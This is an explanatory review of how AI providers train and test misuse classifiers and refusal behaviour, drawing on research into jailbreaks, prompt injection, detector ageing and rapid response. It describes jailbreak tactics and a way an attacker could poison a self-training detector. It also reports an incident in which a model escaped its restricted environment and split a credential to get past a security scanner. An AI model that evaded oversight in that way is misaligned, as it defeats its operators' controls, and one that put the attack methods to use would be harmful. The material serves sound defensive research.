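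Training on conversations with working chemists might help here, in line with Cunningham and colleagues' untested suggestion to use data closer to live traffic. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues identified topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly refused, added them to the permitted list and generated new examples, and false positives fell. A provider could also do this with topics from user complaints, without putting anyone's conversation into the training set.

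### Why weapons suit the method

CBRN weapons are close to an ideal case for training from written rules. The provider can write down what it forbids, partly by citing an international treaty, and can apply the same rule to every user. Real attacks are also rare. The final system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges, including false positives, so even a provider that trained on every attack in its traffic would have few examples.

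Building a weapon also takes many steps, so a classifier can miss some requests and still be useful. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help, as from an unprotected model, and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assume that an attacker as good as their best red-teamer has a 60% chance of getting full help with any one step and a 40% chance of getting half the detail.

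Under these assumptions, the average step succeeds 77% of the time with classifiers, so a ten-step process would succeed about 7% of the time, compared with about 60% without them. These numbers are only illustrative, because the model treats the steps as independent and real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking again. The protection also depends on the process having many steps, and some crimes need far fewer, such as a scam that may need only one convincing email from the model.

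### Does it work for cyber misuse?

For cyber misuse, a provider can still write the rules, but the text of a request often doesn't show which rule applies. Anthropic has published the categories behind the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It prohibits some uses outright, such as ransomware, and considers others clearly benign, such as fixing known bugs.

The difficult cases lie between these, in what Anthropic calls high-risk dual use. This category includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. A hired tester and a criminal can type the same request. Anthropic says that context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission, separates the legitimate cases from the harmful ones.

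When a harmful request and a benign one differ only in the user's intent, synthetic data can't teach a classifier to distinguish them, because a model that writes both will produce the same text with opposite labels. Misuse logs have the same weakness if the classifier sees only the conversation, but information about the account would help.

Anthropic has dealt with the problem partly by giving Fable 5's classifiers a wide "safety margin", which blocks many benign requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. According to CyberScoop, the company admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives as it refined them.

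Anthropic also checks who is asking. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives qualified security professionals access to models with less blocking, in three tiers. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers may still block work that approved users have permission to do.

One of the cyber rules also depends on what other companies release. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Once those models can easily find them, the same request becomes acceptable. Some labels in a training set written from today's rule would then be wrong, although the provider could generate a new set.

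Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini. They chose cyber misuse because harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones, and their training data included harmless prompts chosen because they resembled harmful ones. The attack data came from experts and language models. The resulting probe missed disguised attacks about five times as often as plain ones.

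Those disguised attacks were unlike anything in the training data, as were the very long prompts on which older probe designs did badly. The team largely fixed the problem with long prompts without collecting long examples. Older designs average over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short harmful passage, so the new ones use the highest-scoring part instead. But none of the team's techniques significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. For cyber misuse, classifiers trained on synthetic attacks seem to recognise plain requests well but disguised ones much less well.

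### Fraud, and how to tell whether synthetic data is enough

There is much less evidence on fraud. Neither Constitutional Classifiers paper tests it, and Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or another cyber element. Fraud is also hard to identify without context, since a request for payment reads the same whether or not the invoice is real. It takes many forms, and new ones appear. Anthropic's September 2026 threat-intelligence report lists scams and fraud among its seven areas of harm.

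An experiment on other kinds of harm suggests how to predict whether synthetic data would be enough. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations. The three tasks were recognising high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

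In one version, the model that generated the conversations received only a definition and an example, with no information about the test conversations. For harmful replies, probes trained on 30 examples scored within 0.03 of those trained on 590. For instruction-following, probes trained on 590 examples averaged only 0.71. Probes trained on data like the test set reached 0.98, so the task was not too hard.

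The three tasks differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on other kinds. Within a single kind, they needed similar amounts of data, with about 7 to 11 generated examples giving half the possible improvement. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. Training sets for those last two tasks therefore have to cover many more kinds of conversation.

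Detecting misuse related to CBRN weapons may resemble the high-stakes task, in that a limited list of topics covers most of what matters. Detecting fraud may be more like the instruction-following task. Examples of romance scams might teach a classifier little about fake invoices, in which case it would need examples of both. This is a guess, since Checkervarty did not test fraud, and the "real" conversations in the study came from existing datasets rather than a provider's live traffic.

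A provider could check the guess without misuse logs by generating examples of several kinds of fraud, training a probe on one kind and testing whether it detects the others. This test couldn't reveal a kind of fraud that nobody had thought to include. Investigators who have seen real cases can add it, and a written description may be enough for a model to generate examples.

### Classifiers that read the rules

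The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a policy instead of learning it from labelled examples, did well on ToxicChat with one short policy. OpenAI also ran a harder internal test, in which a model had to apply several policies at once and an item counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking.

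Newer models of this type check the actions of AI agents in addition to text written by people. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes models that take a list of rules written by the user, check a record of an agent's behaviour against it, and identify any rules the agent broke. The 4-billion-parameter version judged 89.3% of cases correctly on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a classifier with adjustable rules can evidently still be less accurate on some material than on other material.

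For chemical weapons, training worked better than prompting. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that they prompted with written instructions and, in one version, 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. But trained filters don't always work better. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that an open model with a few examples in its prompt resisted attacks better than ShieldGemma, a filter that Google had fine-tuned from the same model.

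Independent tests of widely available filters also show no clear advantage for the one with the most experience of live traffic. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 417 harmful prompts and disguised them with published jailbreak methods. They counted an attack as successful if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the model's answer.

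When the target was Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, OpenAI's moderation service let through 14% to 76% of attacks, depending on the method. Prompt Guard, a filter trained on examples of attacks, let through at most 2%. A general-purpose language model used as a filter without special training let through at most 9%.

The moderation service is at a disadvantage in this comparison because OpenAI designed it to recognise harmful content such as hate and self-harm, and many of these attacks hide that content. A filter can also catch nearly every attack by flagging too many harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues therefore paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, and concluded that the filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing ordinary requests.

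## Refusal training and its tests

Refusal training usually has two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model to imitate safe replies to harmful requests. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers to harmful requests, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning needs a good reply for every request, while reinforcement learning needs only the requests and a reliable grader. In both stages, the most useful requests are the ones the model still gets wrong, because more practice on requests it already refuses every time teaches it little.

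Changing what a model refuses takes longer than updating a classifier. A provider can retrain a small classifier without changing the model it runs beside. Refusal training alters weights that the model also uses for coding or medical questions, so the provider has to check each time that the model hasn't become worse at those or started refusing harmless requests. Editing the model's standing instructions is quicker, and OpenAI did this in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that such instructions, though easy to edit, affect answers less than further training does.

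OpenAI has since found a way to partly avoid the delay. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can then tighten refusals for those users without retraining the model, though presumably only in ways it prepared for before release.

### Tactics from real users, text from a model

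The clearest public example of misuse logs used in refusal training is *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Jiang, Rao and colleagues drew on two public chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and selected single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged either the message or the reply. They then sent the messages to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful answer.

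The team read about 200 of these messages and defined 35 jailbreak tactics by hand. GPT-4 then separated the plain request from the tactics around it in every message in the set and described any new tactics. It found about 105,000 uses of a tactic, or six per message, which the team grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. Some of the tactics were new to researchers, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as a joke.

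Jiang and colleagues conclude that real users are the richest source of tactics, but their count doesn't quite establish this. They compared 16,854 real messages with only 400 from PAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps revising its attack on another. The PAIR messages produced 162 clusters, and because a bigger sample nearly always contains more distinct items, 400 real messages might not have produced more. The comparison with public safety-training data of the time is more informative, because samples of 500 prompts from three such datasets produced only 66 to 84 clusters each, fewer than PAIR's smaller sample.

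The team's training set, WildJailbreak, did not include the messages themselves. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests and another 50,000 harmless ones that resembled them. GPT-4 and Mixtral then rewrote these requests using tactics from the catalogue, with two to seven randomly chosen tactics in each harmful rewrite. Filters discarded harmful rewrites that drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. The whole process produced about 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 disguised harmless ones.

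Language models wrote the 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies in WildJailbreak, and about 161,000 of the pairs use tactics from logs of real users' chats. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and each disguised harmful request received the refusal written for its plain version.

### What the training changed

To test the data, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed. They then added different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version had 50,000 examples of each of the four kinds. The table's first three columns of figures show the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

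| Safety data added | Plain requests (HarmBench) | Human-written jailbreaks (DAN) | Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

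Training the model to refuse plain harmful requests did little to protect it from disguised ones. When trained only on harmful requests, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and it did worse against the DAN jailbreaks than the version trained on all the data. Refusal training therefore needs harmless examples for much the same reason that classifiers do.

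The 1.7% figure understates the risk from jailbreaks because the same process generated the training and test prompts. The DAN jailbreaks came from a different source, and 14.0% of them still worked. Training on as few as 2,000 safety examples helped noticeably, but getting more than 95% of responses right took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples.

None of these versions shows how much the real users contributed, because the team didn't train another model on the same number of prompts disguised with invented tactics. The closest evidence comes from using the tactics to attack models. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming and PAIR were nearly tied: WildTeaming found at least one working attack for 79.9% of harmful requests, and PAIR for 78.6%. WildTeaming did better when the test required several different attacks on the same request. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct attacks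 within 30 tries, it succeeded 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%. Real users' tactics may therefore contribute more to the variety of attacks than to their strength, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Training without live attacks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used no logs for its jailbreak training and far fewer examples. The method relies on a model often refusing a plain request for help with a bomb but answering when the user asks for realistic fiction about one. Since the model can already give the right response, training only has to make it do so more consistently.

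The team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and generated several jailbreaks for each, for example by adding a role-play or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 training items, depending on how readily the model refused before training. They trained the model to answer each disguised request with its own refusal of the plain one.

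They measured attacks on two sets. ClearHarm consisted of harmful requests to which the team applied both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The other was the adversarial part of WildguardTest, which the paper calls "human-annotated", so people labelled the attempts but did not necessarily write them. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, including a version trained on replies from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash:

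| Test | Before training | Model's own replies | Older model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | 67.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 89.5% | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 87.5% |

Training on about a thousand made-up jailbreaks stopped most attacks, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The two tests of harmless requests had only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen because they looked harmful, so ordinary users would see a much smaller increase in refusals. Irpan and colleagues left harmless examples out of the training data to compare methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would help. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds one disguised harmless prompt for every harmful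 one.

The comparison with an older model's replies tests whether stored training data becomes outdated. A stored refusal can reflect a policy that the developer has since changed, or the writing of a weaker model. The evidence on jailbreaks was mixed. For Gemini, training on the older replies let more attacks through but caused fewer needless refusals. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 3.9% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded after training on the older replies, compared with 33.7% after training on the model's own replies.

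The harm from stale replies was much clearer in the team's experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Training on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older model, cut Gemini's score on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on Gemini's own replies left it at 89.1%. Replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash may have done less damage because that model was not as old. All these experiments used outdated replies but current attacks, so they don't show how quickly a collection of jailbreaks loses its value.

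A provider could combine this method with misuse logs. A language model could extract the plain request from a logged jailbreak, as GPT-4 did for Jiang and colleagues, and the new model's refusal of that request could replace the old model's reply. But the method only works if the new model refuses the plain request. It can't help with a scam email that looks like ordinary business correspondence, because there is no refusal to copy.

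*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used an even smaller training set of 100 HarmBench prompts paired with public PAIR jailbreaks. Its test set was another 100 in the same format, which makes it a weak test of defenses against unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI instead generates attacks in very large numbers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) list real attacks on deployed models among the usual sources of training data, alongside human red-teamers and prompted language models. They argue that all these datasets are too small, so models learn the particular attacks in them and remain vulnerable to others. Their solution is *self-play*, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against one another. The attacker earns rewards for breaking the defenders, so it has to find new attacks as they improve.

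Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its models on attacks generated by other models. Most of the work concerns *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to follow. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that human red-teamers wrote for a 2025 prompt-injection competition, none succeeded, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is good evidence that training on model-generated attacks can prepare a model for attacks written by people, though the people in this test were working within scenarios set for them. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

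The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks. GPT-Red also learned to steer ordinary conversations towards forbidden help, but Wallace and colleagues describe adding only prompt-injection attacks to GPT-5.6's training. On OpenAI's own jailbreak test, the largest GPT-5.6 model did about as well as its recent predecessors.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

A jailbreak changes how a request looks, but the harmful answer stays much the same. OpenAI made use of this in GPT-5 with an approach it calls *safe-completions*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach and gives the example of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem but refused a slightly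 more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

In the supervised stage, a model receives the relevant safety policy with each request and reasons about it before answering. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The team then removes the policy from the requests and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The model can answer in full, give general information without operational detail, or refuse and suggest something else.

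The main change comes in reinforcement learning. For every answer, graders give a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Detailed instructions for a serious crime get a reward of 0, however helpful they are, because their safety score *s* is 0. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness would get 0.6. The model therefore gets the highest reward by helping as much as the policy allows. Intent still matters in one respect. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it could give another user.

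Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with ordinary refusal training on otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion answers clearly unsafe. In automated grading, safe-completion models failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests for help with crime, but Yuan and colleagues think these failures were mostly less severe.

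In principle, grading the answer should reduce the need for attack examples. Developers don't have to decide what each user intended, and a rule about harmful answers also covers disguised requests that nobody has thought of. But the grader can only penalise harmful answers that the model gives during training, so some training prompts still have to get past the model's existing refusals. The two matched models had the same amount of safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether safe-completions would work with fewer attacks.

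GPT-5's results on known jailbreaks suggest that the effect on robustness was modest. For prompts about non-violent crime, its reasoning model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time, up from 98.5% for o3. The faster model scored 93.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's 93.7%. OpenAI evidently still wants a large supply of attacks, since it later built GPT-Red, whose jailbreak exercises reward the defending model for safe completions as well as refusals.

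### Real conversations as a test

OpenAI's use of live traffic is much better documented for testing than for refusal training. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT. By the time of GPT-5, recent models were getting nearly everything right on OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, so their scores barely differed. The company replaced it with Production Benchmarks, a harder set of long conversations "representative of production data", which may mean they are modelled on real conversations rather than copied from them. On this set, the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the failures in the second to be of low severity.

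OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company built the current version of its benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly. The company runs the tests without classifiers or other outside safeguards, to see how the model behaves alone. A benchmark like this is good for checking whether known weaknesses have improved, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter them, and it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

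OpenAI replays real conversations to estimate how often failures will occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that ordinary safety tests cover too little, don't resemble real use and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. They take past conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. An automated grader then counts the harmful replies. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method was right 92% of the time about whether a problem would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

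Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used this method to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with actual use, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

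The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* welcomes this kind of measurement, arguing that hateful replies matter little if they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for insults, but a single detailed answer about a biological weapon could matter a great deal. If such an answer appeared once in a million replies, OpenAI would have to replay about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI considers conventional tests better for rare but severe risks.

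Replaying conversations probably also underestimates determined attackers. The users in them were responding to the old model, so the test can't show what they would have tried after seeing the new model's reply. OpenAI uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime has a reason to opt out.

OpenAI has used conversations that resemble live traffic in model training in at least one case, though to reduce sycophancy rather than prevent misuse. The company graded GPT-5's responses in such conversations and used the scores as a reward. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy in the faster GPT-5 model fell by 64% on a fixed test. In early measurements on real traffic, it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so the fixed test was a fairly good guide to the improvement in use.

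### Tests built from a model's own misbehaviour

Real use can also reveal failures that don't involve malicious users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried a new model that could work on one task for a very long time, it took unwanted actions of its own that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The staff weren't attacking the model or asking for anything harmful.

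In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for submitting results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, writing in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

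OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole task instead of one action at a time. The team then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

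OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. It also changed training, monitoring and user controls at the same time, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed. The incidents show that real use can supply scenarios that test designers had missed, but are only indirect evidence about attacks by users.

A test built from an incident also becomes less informative if the same incident shapes the model's training. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also explained how one test, which tempts the model with a trap, related to training and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A provider that wants to use misuse logs for both training and testing should keep whole kinds of attack out of training, because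 a model trained on one version of a jailbreak may recognise the next version without being any safer against a new kind of attack.

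## How fast safeguards age without new attacks

People keep inventing jailbreaks after a provider has finished training its safeguards. To see how quickly a detector falls behind, Piet, Huang and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) compiled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks from the prompt alone.

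The version trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The decline was much smaller with a looser threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the final month, compared with 2.0% over the whole period. A provider could therefore offset some of the ageing by accepting ten times as many false alarms, but few providers would want to.

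The pace of decline is uncertain because the final-month figures come from a single training run. When the team repeated the main experiment ten times, the miss rate at a 0.1% false positive rate averaged 4.2%, give or take 2 points.

Even a detector that still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months can leave attackers a reliable way past it. The benchmark contains only universal jailbreaks, which people copy and reuse with new questions, so a single template that the detector misses may work for everyone who copies it.

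### Retraining on the detector's own labels

People could label each week's prompts and the provider could retrain the detector on them, but that much labelling is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried *self-training*, in which people label only the starting data:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives the following week.
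3. The team adds those prompts to the training set, treats the labels as correct, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.
4. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and so on.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as having people label everything. Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. If a new jailbreak is similar enough to older ones for the detector to recognise, adding it to the training set helps the detector recognise the next variation, which may be less similar to the originals.

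The method was much less reliable with less starting data or a weaker model. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed, with weekly retraining in the last two columns.

| Starting data and model | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One month, Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
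| One week, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week, Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One month, TinyLlama (a smaller model) | 1% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month, Llama-3.2-3B with only a final layer trained | 1% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Retraining on human labels kept every version of the detector up to date, but retraining on the detector's own labels sometimes made it worse than not retraining it. After a one-week start, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it monthly instead of weekly removed nearly all the benefit. It then missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for the detector that was never retrained.

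The team also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least sure about. At a 1% false positive rate, this raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than no retraining. Uncertain samples helped OpenAI's moderation classifier because people labelled them, but in self-training the detector labels these samples itself and is most likely to get them wrong.

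Each round of training also uses all earlier prompts, so a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days could not copy the procedure exactly.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Self-training can't do much about attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. For these, Piet and colleagues built a separate system, *active monitoring*, that tests what a prompt does and ignores how it looks.

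The monitor uses OpenAI's moderation service to check whether the model's reply was harmful, and drops the prompt if it wasn't. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question inside it. The monitor replaces that question with ten others, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the ten new prompts to Mistral-7B, a small open model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

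The monitor counts kinds of harm instead of harmful replies because a model given a long prompt will often ignore the replacement and answer the original question. It might then produce ten replies that are all harmful in the same way, which doesn't show that the jailbreak works for anything else.

On the benchmark, active monitoring did worse than the self-trained detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 18.5% of all attempts, while the detector missed 0.2%. Many of the attempts that active monitoring missed had failed, so they matter less. Its false alarms included a request to summarise research on parents' awareness of child abuse.

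The results were very different on two kinds of attack absent from the benchmark, GCG and AutoDAN. Both are automated methods that search for text to add to a harmful question so that a model will answer it. Among the attacks that drew a harmful reply, the self-trained detector missed 90% of AutoDAN attacks and 86% of GCG attacks. Active monitoring missed 49% of AutoDAN attacks and 21% of GCG attacks, using the threshold that had given a 1% false positive rate on the benchmark. Piet and colleagues don't state the detector's false positive rate for this comparison.

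Active monitoring missed these attacks mainly because they are partly gibberish, which makes it hard to separate the jailbreak from the question. It also tends to miss jailbreaks written for a single question, because they stop working when the question changes. Such a jailbreak may be enough for a scammer or malware writer who wants one particular thing.

The monitor needs no training data, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. But it examines a prompt only after the model has replied, so it is better suited to discovering attacks than to blocking them. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could check what it finds and add new kinds of jailbreak to the detector's training set.

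### Public jailbreaks and simulated users

About 3,000 of the benchmark's 3,900 jailbreaks came from 74 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. None came from a provider's misuse logs. Piet and colleagues used archived copies of the site to simulate ten attacks a day. Half the simulated users were novices, who favoured the templates with the most votes, and half were experienced users, who favoured those gaining votes fastest. The team then added a harmful question from existing datasets to each template.

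Most of the other 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. After removing duplicates, the team checked 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the collection and rejected about two-thirds of them, many because they were role-plays that worked for only one purpose.

The experiment therefore measures the value of fresh attacks, wherever they come from. A provider could have collected these templates from public forums and paid people to label them, without training on any customer's conversation. Measuring how many jailbreaks never reach a forum would require a provider's private logs, which Piet and colleagues could not access.

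The benchmark's harmless prompts came from a sample of WildChat conversations, the closest thing it has to a real log. To remove any jailbreaks from that sample, the team had Mistral answer every prompt, then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the moderation service flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks in roughly 19,700 prompts, or about one in 365. The true number could be higher, because this search would miss a jailbreak that failed against Mistral. A sample of 54 is far too small to show how quickly private attacks change.

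Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. A real attacker whose prompt gets blocked can reword it and try again, as the red-teamers did against Anthropic's classifiers. A fixed detector would probably age faster against attackers who do this.

### When the labels are wrong

Piet and colleagues report that self-training did not poison their detector, again because jailbreaks changed slowly. But their benchmark was also unusually favourable because about one prompt in six was a jailbreak.

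Suppose a detector catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. On the full benchmark, it would correctly label about 3,890 prompts as jailbreaks and wrongly label about 20, so 0.5% of its jailbreak labels would be wrong. At the jailbreak rate found in WildChat, 100,000 prompts would give about 273 correct jailbreak labels and 100 wrong ones. More than a quarter of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks in the next training set would then be harmless. If the false positive rate were 1%, nearly four-fifths would be harmless.

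A detector trained on those labels might learn to flag more harmless prompts and pass the mistake on to its successor. A provider could prevent this by having people check every flagged prompt, which in this example means reading fewer than 400 out of 100,000. But this review would miss any jailbreaks that the detector had labelled harmless.

An attacker could exploit those missed jailbreaks by sending many mild versions of a new jailbreak that the detector scores as safe, waiting for the detector to retrain, then sending slightly stronger ones. Each round would train the detector to treat this style of prompt as harmless. The attacker could also put phrases from known jailbreaks into ordinary requests to try to make the detector block other people's harmless prompts.

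Neither attack would need the thumbs-up votes that Hillel and colleagues used to poison a chatbot, and there would be no reviewer to fool. How well the attacks would work is unknown, because Piet and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to influence training. Their experiment with uncertain prompts shows that training a detector on its own labels can make it worse, even without an attacker.

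Active monitoring should be harder to fool in this way because its labels depend on how the model responds to a prompt. An attacker can easily make a jailbreak look harmless, but a universal jailbreak is useless unless it produces harmful answers. A provider could also test each new detector on a fixed set of human-labelled prompts before release, which should show whether it has become worse at detecting familiar attacks.

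### How far one example goes

A provider may need only one example of a new kind of jailbreak to adapt its defences, whereas self-training assumes a steady supply. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences that adapt after somebody notices a successful attack. It used six published jailbreak strategies, including encoding a request in a cipher and gradually steering a conversation towards a forbidden topic.

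For each strategy, the team showed a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to write others in the same style with different harmful goals, a method they call *jailbreak proliferation*. After 1,000 attempts per strategy, they fine-tuned a classifier on the results and harmless WildChat prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

New attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, averaged over three target models. Altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen, such as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. When the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the one observed jailbreak, 12% of attacks across the two test sets still worked, compared with about 1.3% after full proliferation.

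In a method that needs less computing power, a language model wrote text-matching rules to block the jailbreaks. After one example, the rules also cut the success of attacks using the same strategy more than 15-fold, but they were much weaker against the altered versions. Testing a fix only against the attack that prompted it can therefore overstate how well it works.

These results mean a classifier needs far fewer real attacks, but somebody still has to notice the first one. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and suggested bug bounties and monitoring to find new jailbreaks early. The examples in their experiment came from attack software, not users. An example from a misuse log, a forum or a researcher is about equally useful for training, provided it arrives quickly.

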